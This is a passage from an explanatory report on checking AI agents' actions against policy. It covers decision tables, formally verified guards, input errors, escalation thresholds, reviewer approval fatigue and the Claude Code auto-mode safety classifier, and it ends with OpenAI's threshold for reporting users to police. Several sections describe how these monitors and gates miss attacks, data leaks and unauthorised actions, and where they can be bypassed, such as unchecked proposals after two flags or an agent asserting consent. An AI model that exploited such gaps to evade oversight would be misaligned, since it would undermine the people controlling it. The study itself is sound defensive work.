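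ToolGuard, by Zwerdling and colleagues, tests the rules on examples instead. As Yu and colleagues describe it, a model writes code to guard each tool, along with examples of calls that comply with or violate the policy. ToolGuard turns the examples into tests and has the model rewrite the code until it passes them. This can catch code that handles an example wrongly. But if the model extracts the wrong refund limit, such as $1,000, it may write a test that requires the code to approve a $500 refund that the policy forbids. Zwerdling and colleagues evaluated ToolGuard with a separate set of 61 hand-written tests, which don't depend on the model's interpretation of the policy.

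### Proving that code matches a specification

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) checks generated code with a proof instead of examples. A model turns a written security request into a Python function that allows or blocks an action. It also writes a formal contract, which states what must be true before the function runs and what the function then guarantees. The verification program Nagini tries to prove that the function fulfils the contract for every possible input. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises its work.

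The proof compares two texts that a model wrote from the same request. If the model wrote a $100 limit as $1,000 in both, the proof would still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the user confirming that the contract expresses what they meant. VeriGuard prompts the user to clarify ambiguities in the request, but if no user is available, a model chooses the most plausible reading.

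In tests on the ASB security benchmark, VeriGuard and a simpler guard, in which a language model judged each action directly, both reduced successful attacks to zero with all four models. Agents completed more of their tasks with VeriGuard. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, they completed 63.3%, compared with 40.2% for the simpler guard. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added the proof, so these tests don't show how many errors the proof prevents.

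In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) tried to make the human review easier. For each rule in a policy, a model writes a program that checks the agent's actions, a formal specification in Lean, and a proof that the program gives the answer the specification requires in every case. A person then only has to compare the specification with the policy, because Lean checks the proof. For the $100 refund limit, the specification might be a single line, while the program would also have to find the amount and handle missing data.

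They tested these programs on the 114 phone-company tasks in τ²-bench, in a version where the agent has all the customer's information from the start. The agent used a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters.

| Checks on the agent | Average success |
| --- | --- |
| none | 32.2% |
| rules from the policy | 42.1% |
| also rules from recorded runs | 71.1% |
| also a list of tool calls that each request needs | 87.7% |
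| all of these, with Lean programs for the policy rules | 83.8% |

People had checked the Python programs behind the middle three results, so the automatically proved Lean programs came close to the best hand-checked version. But rules from the policy account for only about ten points of the improvement. Most of it came from other sources, including rules that Bhat and colleagues added after studying a few runs on the benchmark. Those additions might help an agent less on new tasks.

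The recorded runs also exposed an error in the policy, which became visible only when somebody compared the agent's actions with the expected results. The policy allowed the agent to add up to 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, but the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. A proof that the program enforced "at most 2 GB" would have succeeded, and a table with that rule could have been complete. Even a careful reviewer would have approved the specification, because it matched the document.

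### Reviewing one requirement at a time

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, measured how often specifications for access policies are wrong after a person has approved them. Their system, AutoCedar, first sets limits on what a policy may permit, then has a model write the policy in Cedar.

Each limit is either a floor, which is a set of requests that the policy must permit, or a ceiling, which is a set outside which it may not permit any. In the refund example, one floor would contain refunds of up to $100 for verified customers without a fraud flag. If the ceiling contained the same refunds, the policy would have to permit exactly those. An SMT solver checks that the policy permits everything in the floor and nothing outside the ceiling. If the policy fails, the model receives a request that the policy handled wrongly and tries again. The limits stay fixed, so the model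 can't pass by weakening them.

A person or another model reviews the limits in small pieces, comparing a sentence from the policy with a plain-English version of its formal condition and accepting or rejecting the match. Before the model writes the policy, the solver also checks that the conditions in each floor can all be true at once, to catch requirements that contradict each other.

AutoCedar also asks the reviewer whether the document's list of permitted cases is complete, if the document doesn't say. Most of the other pipelines leave this question out. If the list is complete, the floors and the ceiling coincide, and AutoCedar denies everything not on it. If it isn't, some requests lie between the floors and the ceiling, and the final policy may permit or deny them. These requests are gaps in the written policy. The question brings them to the reviewer's attention, but it covers each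 kind of action as a whole and doesn't list the individual cases.

Vatsa and colleagues tested AutoCedar on 200 written requirements, each with a correct policy for comparison. AutoCedar produced an equivalent policy in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote policies directly. Three of AutoCedar's runs didn't finish, and the remaining 19 produced wrong policies.

All 19 wrong policies had passed the solver's checks because the limits themselves were wrong. In 17 cases, a floor required the policy to permit requests that it should have denied. Each time, the solver correctly enforced a misreading that the reviewer had approved.

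For example, one sentence in a policy for an online music album lets band members download the tracks. If the model represents this as a user whose role is "band member", members of any band can download the album. The condition looks like a close match for the sentence and would pass every later check, so the reviewer has to notice that the role doesn't specify which band. In the run that Vatsa and colleagues describe, the model avoided this mistake by giving each album its own list of band members.

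AutoCedar also did well on three real requirements documents, for course registration, conference management and health records. Vatsa and colleagues derived 316 requests from these documents. AutoCedar's policies could represent 270 of them and decided 268 correctly. Policies that the model wrote directly could represent 253 and decided 109 correctly.

The error rate in practice could be higher or lower. A model wrote the 200 requirements from formal specifications, so they are probably clearer than a typical company policy. Vatsa and colleagues also haven't tested AutoCedar with human reviewers. A manager who knows the refund policy might notice a wrong limit that a model would approve, but might also stop reading the matches after the first fifty and approve the rest.

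## Errors in the inputs that a table reads

Even a table that matches the company's policy exactly gives the wrong outcome if one of its inputs is wrong. If the company's records list an impostor as verified, the repaired refund table approves the impostor's $80 request.

### Records, customers and models as sources

An input can come from a database field, something the customer says, or a language model's reading of text. Database fields are probably the most reliable, but they go out of date, and code can misread them. *Think Before You Act* (2026), which presents a decision gate called JevAct, had a model write code that looks for policy violations in the results of earlier tool calls. On airline tasks the model had not seen, the first version of the code wrongly flagged 11.3% of correct calls. Typically, the code treated the error message "User not found" as a customer record or used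 a reservation after a later result had replaced it. The model then reviewed up to 16 calls that its code had flagged and corrected the bugs, which cut the false alarms to 1.4%.

Some customer statements, such as "I'm a gold member", are claims that the company can check against its records. Reddy and colleagues list acting on an unverified claim among the failures that produce no error message. The remedy is to take the membership level from the database instead of from the customer. But a statement such as "yes, cancel it" is itself the confirmation that the rule requires, and no older record can replace it.

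Someone or something still has to determine what the "yes" refers to. In LeanGuard, the gate by Sankar and colleagues, a confirmation is valid for one use, for one exact action, and only while the relevant records stay the same. However, the machine-checked proofs don't cover the earlier step of converting a conversation into a confirmation. In the τ²-bench tests, a separate model call replaced the confirmation screen, and an audit found that it had produced some incorrect confirmations. A screen with a button would avoid this source of error.

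Some facts exist only in text, such as a customer's reason for cancelling, so a model has to read them. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes a way to catch some of the model's errors. The model proposes a fact together with a supporting quotation. Ordinary code checks that the quotation appears word for word in the source and contains the proposed value, and a rule then accepts or rejects the fact. This catches invented quotations, but the model can still misunderstand a real one. If a customer mentions that a parent was ill last year, the model could quote the sentence accurately and still be wrong to record illness as the reason for cancelling.

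NOMOS also rejects facts that the agent itself asserts, so the agent can't satisfy a rule by saying that the customer has agreed.

### How often an input error changes the outcome

Suppose the refund table's amount is wrong in 1% of requests, the identity status in 2% and the fraud flag in 3%, and the errors are independent. The chance that all three inputs are right is:

> 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.941

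About 589 of every 10,000 requests therefore have at least one wrong input. The share of fully correct requests would be 94% if the errors never occurred together, and could be as high as 97% if they tended to occur together, for example because one model misread the same message in several ways. The problem grows with the number of columns. With ten independent inputs that are each wrong 2% of the time, only 82% of requests have no error.

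Many of these errors don't change the outcome. For example, $250 and $350 are both over the $100 limit, so reading one as the other makes no difference. Reading $95 as $105 sends a refund to staff that the agent could have approved, and reading $105 as $95 lets the agent approve a refund that should have gone to staff. An error of $5 can matter only for amounts from $96 to $105. Dropping the last digit is much worse, because it can bring amounts far over the limit under it, as when $250 is read as $25.

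The other inputs can also keep an error in one input from changing the result. The figures below are for the repaired table with the error rates above, assuming that no error moves the amount across the $100 boundary.

| True case | Correct outcome | Chance of a wrong outcome | Chance of a wrong payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50, verified, no flag | approve | 4.9% | 0% |
| $250, verified, no flag | escalate | 1.9% | 0% |
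| $50, unverified, no flag | refuse | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| $50, verified, flag | escalate | 3.0% | 2.9% |

For the $250 request, a false fraud flag does not change the outcome because the case goes to staff anyway. For the $50 request on a flagged account, missing the flag almost always leads to a payment. A company choosing which input to improve should count wrong payments and wrongly refused customers separately, because a single accuracy figure does not distinguish between them.

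Choosing a different source for an input can remove an error. If the table gets the refund amount from a model's reading of a receipt, a misreading can let a large refund through. The gate can instead take the amount from the refund call itself, so that it checks the amount the company will pay. The agent may still refund the wrong sum, but it can't pay more than $100 in one call without approval.

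### "Unknown" as a value

A lookup can also fail to return a value, for example because the identity service is down or the field is blank. If the identity input allows only "yes" or "no", the software will record an answer that the lookup didn't provide. The table's author can avoid this by adding a third value, "unknown".

The repaired refund table then has 6,000 configurations and a gap of 1,000, as it did with the "pending" status. The 1,000 uncovered configurations are those in which the customer's identity is unknown and the account has no flag. Unlike "pending", which describes the customer, "unknown" describes the result of the company's own lookup, so repeating the lookup may resolve it.

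A fifth row could send these cases to staff if a second lookup also fails. Refusing them would turn away genuine customers because of an outage, while approving them would let impostors through. If the author then also adds "unknown" as a value for the fraud flag, the table has 9,000 configurations and a new gap of 3,000, one for each combination of amount and identity status.

A checker reports these gaps only if the rows name the values they accept. If row 3 applied to any identity status "other than yes", instead of to "no", it would also match "unknown". The agent would then refuse everyone during an outage, and the checker would find nothing missing. If rows 1 and 2 accepted any fraud flag "other than yes", the agent could pay small refunds whenever the fraud check failed to return a result, even though the table could be complete and free of conflicts.

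The cause of a missing value affects what the agent should do next. Handschuh and colleagues distinguish four results: a failed model call, a reply in the wrong format, a judgement that the evidence is unclear, and an unknown fact. Retrying may fix a failed call, but if the evidence is unclear, the agent probably has to ask the customer or a member of staff.

### Rules that require a fact and rules that forbid on one

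Two rules can agree whenever the data are complete but give opposite answers when a fact is missing. For example, if an account has no fraud check result, a rule that requires a clear check before a refund blocks the refund, while a rule that only forbids refunds on flagged accounts allows it.

| Result of the fraud check | "Require a clear check" | "Forbid if flagged" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| clear | allow | allow |
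| flagged | block | block |
| missing | block | allow |

If the result of an account check is missing, a rule that requires a clear check blocks the call, but a rule that prohibits calls on flagged accounts does not. Yu and colleagues therefore designed NOMOS to prefer requirements for policy clauses about confirmation and authorization.

In Yu and colleagues' Slack tests, one prohibition depended on an argument called `recipient`, which some of the tools it guarded didn't have. For those tools, the condition was always false, so the rule never blocked anything. Of 105 attempted attacks, 15 made the agent carry out a harmful call. When Yu and colleagues replaced the condition with a broader one that could read the tools' other arguments, no attacks succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

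The word "not" causes the same problem inside a longer condition. If software treats a missing flag as false, "not flagged" becomes true. LeanGuard avoids this by failing closed when the flag is missing. In the rule language that Handschuh and colleagues use, "not flagged" is true only if the programmer has declared the list of flags complete, and is otherwise unknown. That declaration makes sense if the fraud team keeps a full list of flagged accounts, but the software must also confirm that it read the list.

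A row that names its values matches only inputs that have those values. Row 1 of the repaired refund table matches only if the flag is "no", so it doesn't match when the flag is missing. Whether the refund then stops depends on what the gate does when no row matches.

### Conflict checks on changing rules in VEPA

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich et al., 2026) tests a system in which a model supplies the inputs and also keeps rewriting the rules. For each agent action, a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fills in a form called a typed event. The form covers the actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorization, context and tool, and each field accepts only values from a fixed list. The model must enter "unknown" if the record of the agent's work doesn't support a value.

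Rules then allow or refuse the action. For example, one rule refuses any action that would send confidential data to a recipient outside the organisation. After each round, the system receives the correct answers for half of the cases, and a larger model proposes changes to fix the mistakes. A program rejects any version with invalid conditions or with two rules that overlap and give opposite answers. It returns an example of the conflict to the model so that the model can try again.

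A new rule doesn't take effect until enough past cases support it. VEPA estimates the rule's error rate from the cases it matches, and activates the rule if the median estimate is at most 5%. With s supporting cases and no contradictions, the median is:

> 1 − 0.5^(1/(s + 1))

The estimate first falls below 5% at 13 supporting cases with no contradictions. One contradiction raises the number needed to about 32, and two raise it to about 51. The estimate is probably too favourable, because it can include the cases that led the model to write the rule.

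The tests used recorded agent behaviour from three safety benchmarks with 3,293 cases between them. By the last round, the active rules decided about 80% of cases on ASSEBench-Safety, 89% on ASSEBench-Security and 88% on ATBench. Nguyen and colleagues measured quality with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms, averaged over "allow" and "refuse". On the cases the rules decided, VEPA scored 0.81 on ASSEBench-Safety and 0.76 on ATBench, compared with 0.79 and 0.67 for the best alternatives. On a mixture of all three benchmarks, it scored 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the best guard that kept its lessons as ordinary text.

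Removing the program that checks the rules lowered F1 on the mixture by 0.13, more than removing any other part of the system did. Of the experiments discussed so far, this one comes closest to directly testing whether conflict checks improve decisions. But the program also rejects invalid rules, so conflicts may account for only part of the drop. The test also counted every case without a matching rule as an error, so some of the drop could come from a change in how many cases the rules covered. A model that proposes up to 30 new versions in each round also probably creates more conflicts than a manager who edits a refund table twice a year.

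VEPA doesn't search for gaps. If no active rule matches a case, the rules abstain, and a model judges the case using the rules as a reference. In the last round, this happened in 11% to 20% of cases on the three benchmarks. An abstention is at least visible, unlike an "otherwise: allow" row, and a company could send those cases to staff. VEPA has only two outcomes, and Nguyen and colleagues leave escalation to future work.

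The guarantee that no two rules conflict applies only once the form is filled in. If the small model records an outside recipient as an employee, the rules will consistently give the wrong answer. The F1 scores combine such misreadings with errors in the rules, so they don't show how common misreadings are. VEPA also treats "unknown" as an ordinary value, so a condition such as "recipient not in this list" matches an unknown recipient unless the list includes "unknown". The model's instructions for writing rules include a warning about this, but the program doesn't check for it.

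### Yes-or-no questions with a fixed expression

JevAct limits the model to answering narrow questions. Before deployment, Claude Opus 4.6 turns the policy into yes-or-no questions, a logical expression that combines the answers, and code that computes facts from records, such as the hours since a booking. When the agent proposes a change, the code checks the records, and a model called Kev reads the conversation and estimates the probability that the answer to each question is "yes". The change passes if the code finds no violation and the expression is true.

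For a cancellation, the expression joins eight answers with "and", including whether the customer asked for it, whether they confirmed it, and whether no part of the trip has been flown. One of the eight is whether at least one of the airline's four grounds for cancelling applies, so the model still has to evaluate that part of the rule itself, although a table could do so from four separate inputs.

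An answer counts as "no" only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less, so an uncertain answer doesn't count against the call. This avoids needless interruptions, but a rule that required a fact would stop the call unless the fact was confirmed. If JevAct flags a proposal twice, the agent's next proposal goes through without a check. The gate can improve an agent's decisions, but it can't guarantee that a forbidden call never runs.

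*Think Before You Act* compares the parts of the gate on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, with one attempt per task and GPT-4.1 as the agent.

| Gate | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| none | 50.0% |
| Kev's answers only | 57.1% |
| code only | 68.0% |
| both | 72.0% |
| every change flagged once, without checking it | 50.0% |

The code contributed more than the model's answers, and code alone and the full gate differed by only two tasks. With three attempts per task, the share of airline tasks completed on all three attempts rose for four of six agents and fell for two. The gains on phone-company tasks were larger but disappeared in a test where a different model played the customer.

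A separate test measured Kev's judgements directly on 260 proposed airline changes, 101 of them wrong. Kev flagged 32 of the wrong changes and two of the 159 correct ones. Kev could not have caught all the others by reading better, because 42 of the wrong changes violated nothing the questions asked about. The questions came from the policy, and these changes were wrong because they departed from what the customer had asked for. Long conversations made reading harder for a smaller version of Kev, which caught two of the 32 wrong changes with the longest inputs. The full-size version caught 11 of them.

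### When the model also applies the rules

A company can also give the model the table itself. In *DMN-Guided Prompting*, Abedi and Jalali (2025) put a DMN file in a prompt and had the model find the inputs in a text, evaluate the tables and return the matching message. They used nine tables to generate feedback on Stockholm University students' designs for a loan process, and an instructor marked the feedback as correct or incorrect.

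GPT-4o's feedback was correct 87% of the time when the prompt contained a decision table, and 54% when it described the same logic as reasoning steps. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 65% and 52%. Tables may therefore make clearer prompts than prose, at least for these older models. But a 13% error rate is high for decisions about money, and a DMN engine would have applied the rows without error.

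Some errors came from misread inputs, including two cases in which GPT-4o failed to recognise a merged task because students had given it an unexpected name. Abedi and Jalali also found that the prompt needed worked examples to prevent mistakes at the boundaries of number ranges, which ordinary code compares exactly.

Their introductory example shows that a table in a prompt can also go unchecked. The table approves or reviews loans for applicants who earn over $50,000 and have a sufficient credit score, and a last row with "any" in both columns declines everyone. The table is labeled "Unique", but the last row overlaps the other two rows and gives a different outcome, so a checker would report two conflicts. The model reads the rows from top to bottom, as under the "first" policy, so the mistake has no visible effect.

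*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) tested a similar division of labour on real cases at Erste Bank in Austria. Claude Opus 4.8 extracted 36 rules from the bank's 90-paragraph lending policy, then judged 11 corporate loan applications against each rule.

| Verdict | Checks |
| --- | --- |
| compliant | 290 |
| policy exception | 41 |
| non-compliant | 38 |
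| missing information | 25 |
| manual review required | 2 |
| Total | 396 |

The applications contained 13 known policy exceptions, which are departures from policy that staff must declare. The model flagged 11 of them. In one miss, it identified the exception but marked the rule as satisfied because the application already mentioned it. Only the other miss was an error in reading the facts. The application listed conditions from an earlier loan, and the model could not determine whether they applied to the new one.

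The model also found exceptions that staff had overlooked. But it tended to flag too much, and Voboril didn't count the false alarms because that would have taken too much expert time. The model also reported that one application lacked an industry risk analysis, which was correct for the documents it had received, but it hadn't received the full set. A checker that refused loans on this basis would have rejected applications because its own input was incomplete.

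### Reading the facts and choosing the action

These four systems faced different tasks and used different measures, so their results can't rank them.

| System | Finds the facts | Applies the rules | Unclear facts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VEPA | mostly a model | code | "unknown"; a model decides if no rule matches | F1 of 0.76 to 0.86 on cases the rules decided |
| JevAct | code for records, a model for conversation | code | count as "yes" | Kev caught 32 of 101 wrong calls and flagged 2 of 159 correct ones |
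| DMN-guided prompting | a model | a model | no separate value | 87% correct with GPT-4o |
| Loan checker | a model | a model | "missing information" or "manual review" | 11 of 13 known exceptions found, false alarms not counted |

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, provide a better test of how to divide the work. They gave 18 models 19,663 situations from simulated environments, customer service, web browsing and coding, and asked separately about the facts of each situation and the best next action. For the six most accurate models, between 73% and 85% of wrong actions were in situations where the model had answered every factual question correctly. The best model, GPT-6.1, got all the facts right in 94.3% of situations and chose the right action in 88.4%.

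They also generated situations in which the facts fully determined the action, as they do in a complete decision table. When code chose the action from the models' own factual answers, the action was right 96% to 100% of the time. Some of these models did 20 to 45 points worse when they had to work out the facts and choose the action in one step than when they were given the facts. This is strong evidence for having code apply the table, even if a model has to supply some of the inputs.

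How much correct inputs help depends on whether the table has the right columns. In the more realistic situations, giving the models correct answers to the factual questions raised accuracy by at most seven points for all but two models, because the questions often left out something the decision needed. Reading the inputs can also be difficult. In *SafePyramid* (2026), models check conversations against written policies, and when the rules don't interact, the main difficulty appears to be matching each requirement to the evidence in the conversation.

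Li and colleagues also changed the rules in some situations. Models usually read the new rule correctly but followed it in only 22% to 72% of cases. If a company lowers its refund limit to $50, an agent that applies the policy itself may read the new limit correctly and still approve an $80 refund. A gate that evaluates the updated table will block the next $80 refund.

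## Setting escalation thresholds and handling escalated cases

A completeness and consistency check shows that a table applies its refund limit to every request, but not that the limit is right. The right limit depends on how often approvals are wrong, how much the wrong ones cost, and how many of them staff would catch.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose the agent is about to approve a refund. Let p be the chance that the approval is wrong, L the loss if it is, c the share of wrong approvals that a reviewer catches, and R the cost of a review. Without a review, the company loses pL on average. With one, it pays R and still loses L whenever the reviewer misses an error, which averages R + p(1 − c)L. The review is cheaper if R + p(1 − c)L is less than pL, which simplifies to:

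> escalate if p × L × c > R

Suppose 2% of approvals are wrong, reviewers catch 80% of the errors, a review costs $4, and a wrong refund costs the company the full amount, L. The agent should escalate if 0.02 × 0.8 × L is more than $4, so the threshold is a refund of $250. If reviewers catch only 40% of the errors, the threshold rises to $500.

A company can also use the rule to calculate the error rate that would justify its current limit. With the same reviewers and costs, a $100 limit makes sense if 5% of approvals of that size would be wrong. If an audit of past refunds shows an error rate of 2%, reviewing a $100 request costs $4 and saves only $1.60 on average.

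Different rows can justify different thresholds. If 20% of approvals on flagged accounts would be wrong, the threshold for those accounts is $25. A lower threshold for riskier accounts also fits the monotonicity property. The repaired refund table escalates every request on a flagged account, even one for $10, where the review costs more than it saves. The company may still want those reviews if they help the fraud team recognise new schemes.

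### What the rule leaves out

Reviewers also refuse legitimate requests by mistake. If they refuse 1% of legitimate requests, and each mistake costs the company $50 in lost business, a review costs about 49 cents more on average and the threshold rises from $250 to about $281.

Averages can also be a poor guide to rare, large losses. Suppose one approval in a million leads to a loss of $2 million. A review that catches 80% of such errors saves an average of $1.60 per approval, so under the rule it isn't worth $4. But a small company might not survive the loss, so it would be sensible to pay more than $1.60 per review to reduce the risk.

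The company also can't measure such a small chance from its own records. If it finds no errors in 10,000 past approvals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, reviewing an approval that could lose $2 million would save $480 on average, so the company can't tell from these records whether it should always review such cases or never review them.

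Some harms, such as revealing a customer's address to a violent former partner, have no agreed monetary value. A company can escalate or refuse all such cases without estimating L, but it must then pay for the reviews.

The limit can also change the error rate. If fraudsters learn that staff see only requests over $250, they will ask for $249, and p will rise just below the limit. The company therefore has to keep auditing the refunds that nobody reviews.

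### Approving by habit

The number c is easy to overestimate. Some of the best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

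Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

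These catch rates would greatly affect the refund threshold if the error rate stayed at 2% and a review still cost $4.

| Share of errors caught | Threshold |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | $250 |
| 40% | $500 |
| 17% | $1,176 |
| 5% | $4,000 |

A high threshold in this table doesn't mean the approvals are safe. Approving a $3,000 refund with a 2% chance of error costs $60 on average, and a reviewer who catches 5% of errors saves only $3 of that. The company would do better to improve the review or reduce the errors than to let the agent approve $3,000 refunds.

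The study probably understates how well refund staff would do. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and someone whose whole job is reviewing refunds may pay more attention. Anthropic also ran the study to support replacing the prompts. The decline during a session may be partly because the testers who clicked fastest were more likely to reach 50 prompts. But even the early figure is very low for commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous.

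If attention does fall as the number of prompts rises, the threshold a company chooses also affects its catch rate. Lowering the threshold sends staff more requests, most of them legitimate, and they may miss more of the bad ones. More money could even get through if the extra reviews distracted staff from the largest requests.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the whole plans they are asked to approve, but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read the plans. It doesn't show that they notice more dangers, because people can dislike a plan for many harmless reasons. A refund system could send staff one summary of a case instead of a prompt for every tool call. The summary should include the decision-table row that caused the escalation, the input values, and any missing facts. With only a note such as "Needs further review", the reviewer would have to start the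 case again.

People can also switch off the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used the mode that bypasses permissions or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. Refund staff shouldn't have that option, but they can get the same result by approving everything in the queue.

A company can measure its own catch rate by adding fake requests with known errors to the queue and blocking payment on any that staff approve. If staff caught 40 of 50, the estimate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. The threshold would then be between $225 and $300, which is precise enough for most refund policies.

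### Replacing the prompt with a classifier

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which another model decides whether an action can go ahead. In August 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. In the tester study, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the tester had approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943.

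The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without the classifier's review. For other actions, the classifier's first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans toward blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision.

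An earlier evaluation by Anthropic measured the two stages on real actions by its employees' agents and on invented attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real unauthorised actions missed (of 52) | Invented data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| first stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 harmless actions and 50 dangerous ones. The first stage alone would block 850 harmless actions and miss about three dangerous ones, while both stages together would block 40 and miss about eight or nine. If each needless block cost $4 of somebody's time, using the first stage alone would be worth it if each missed dangerous action cost more than about $620. The 17% miss rate for both stages is uncertain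 because it comes from 52 actions, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't clearly allowed the agent to overwrite the project's history. A refund system has the same difficulty working out what a customer's "yes" refers to.

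Error rates also depend heavily on the test. The classifier missed 12% of attacks devised by the safety company Apollo Research, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it against them. But it missed most of the risky actions in a stress test of deliberately ambiguous requests, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The 89% result came from clearly dangerous commands, so it probably overstates performance on borderline cases, the cases a company most needs to escalate.

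Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. If it is running without a screen on which to ask for approval, it stops instead. A refund agent needs a similar rule for nights and weekends, such as holding the payment until staff return. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, which is sensible if such changes are rare enough for people to read each one.

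OpenAI uses a related design for Dots, its personal agents. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that the user sets and a separate check before the agent acts.

### An escalation floor

A company can also let a model judge each case while a fixed rule limits how lenient it can be. Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026), in *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, tested this on the onboarding of new staff at a contact-centre company. For each new employee, a model proposes one of three levels of control, which are, from least to most cautious, standard, enhanced and human approval. Ordinary code calculates an escalation floor, the least cautious level that the policy allows. Written as a decision table, the policy is:

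| Data access | Employee | Floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| high | manager, executive or contractor | human approval |
| high | anyone else | enhanced |
| low or medium | contractor | enhanced |
| low or medium | anyone else | standard |

The system carries out either the model's proposal or the floor set by the policy rules, whichever is more cautious. If several rules set a floor, the most cautious one applies. If the model proposes "enhanced" for a contractor with high data access, the case still goes to a person, because the floor is human approval. If the model proposes human approval where the floor is "standard", the proposal stands. When the model's reply is unusable, code applies the policy without it. Sensitive steps then wait until somebody approves them.

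The table is complete and has no overlaps, but the code behind it treats every access level other than "high" as lower. If the company added an "administrator" level, the code would hide the gap in the table, just as an "otherwise" row would.

The researchers used 166 synthetic employee profiles supplied by the company, 43 of which required human approval. They tested two small models, Qwen2.5 and llama3.1, each with about 8 billion parameters.

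| | Required approvals sent to a person | Needless requests for approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 alone | 0 of 43 | 0 of 123 |
| Qwen2.5 with the floor | 43 of 43 | 0 of 123 |
| llama3.1 alone | 43 of 43 | 10 of 123 |
| llama3.1 with the floor | 43 of 43 | 8 of 123 |

Qwen2.5 gave all 43 sensitive profiles the enhanced level, one step below what the policy required. Its decisions about whether a person had to approve were still correct 74% of the time across all cases, because most profiles didn't need approval. A company that looked only at overall accuracy could have missed the problem.

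The perfect scores with the floor follow from the design, as do the zero violation rates in the gate experiments. The floor can't correct a model that escalates too much. The small drop for llama3.1 is variation between runs. Needless escalations take up staff time and may make reviewers less attentive.

The models didn't have the policy, so Qwen2.5's score of zero doesn't show that it would fail to follow a written rule. The results also don't support using a model for this decision. In one typical run, the floor overrode Qwen2.5 on 143 of the 166 profiles, and code that applied the policy without a model got every case right. A model would be useful if it detected a good reason for more caution that the table's inputs left out, but the test had no such cases.

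Some refund requests probably call for more caution than the decision table requires. If a verified customer asks for $80 and the conversation suggests that a stranger is dictating the answers, the table sets a floor of "approve", but the model could escalate. It could never approve a $250 request on its own. The company would have to decide whether the model could also refuse. In the onboarding system, the most cautious outcome is always to have a person decide, so an overcautious model mostly wastes time. A refund agent that could refuse might turn away genuine customers without anyone reviewing the case. The company can avoid this by letting the model change "approve" only to "escalate".

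### OpenAI's threshold for contacting the police

A dispute over OpenAI's rule for reporting ChatGPT users to the police shows how hard it is to set a threshold when people could die. Staff decide whether to report a user after software flags the account. The rule required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by the litigation firm Edelson.

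Ali reports in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had banned an account belonging to the suspect about eight months earlier without informing the police, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. In June 2025, an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered a ban and a referral. They banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral. Van Dort (2026) writes in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. Edelson cites Wall Street Journal reporting that some of them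 wanted to contact the police.

The rule therefore had no gap here. Written as a table, the rule has two yes-or-no inputs, "credible" and "imminent", and only one of the four combinations leads to a referral. The reviewers placed the case in one of the other three. The table would have passed a completeness check, because the dispute is about where the threshold should be and what evidence makes a risk imminent.

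O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user who is planning violence may not mention the target, means and timing. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. O'Leary wrote the letter 16 days after the shooting and dated the work with experts to "several months" before the letter, so at least part of the change probably came before the shooting.

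The rule's wording changed much less than its application. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) still refers to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A program comparing the old and new rules as tables would probably find almost no difference, because the change is in how reviewers decide that a risk is imminent.

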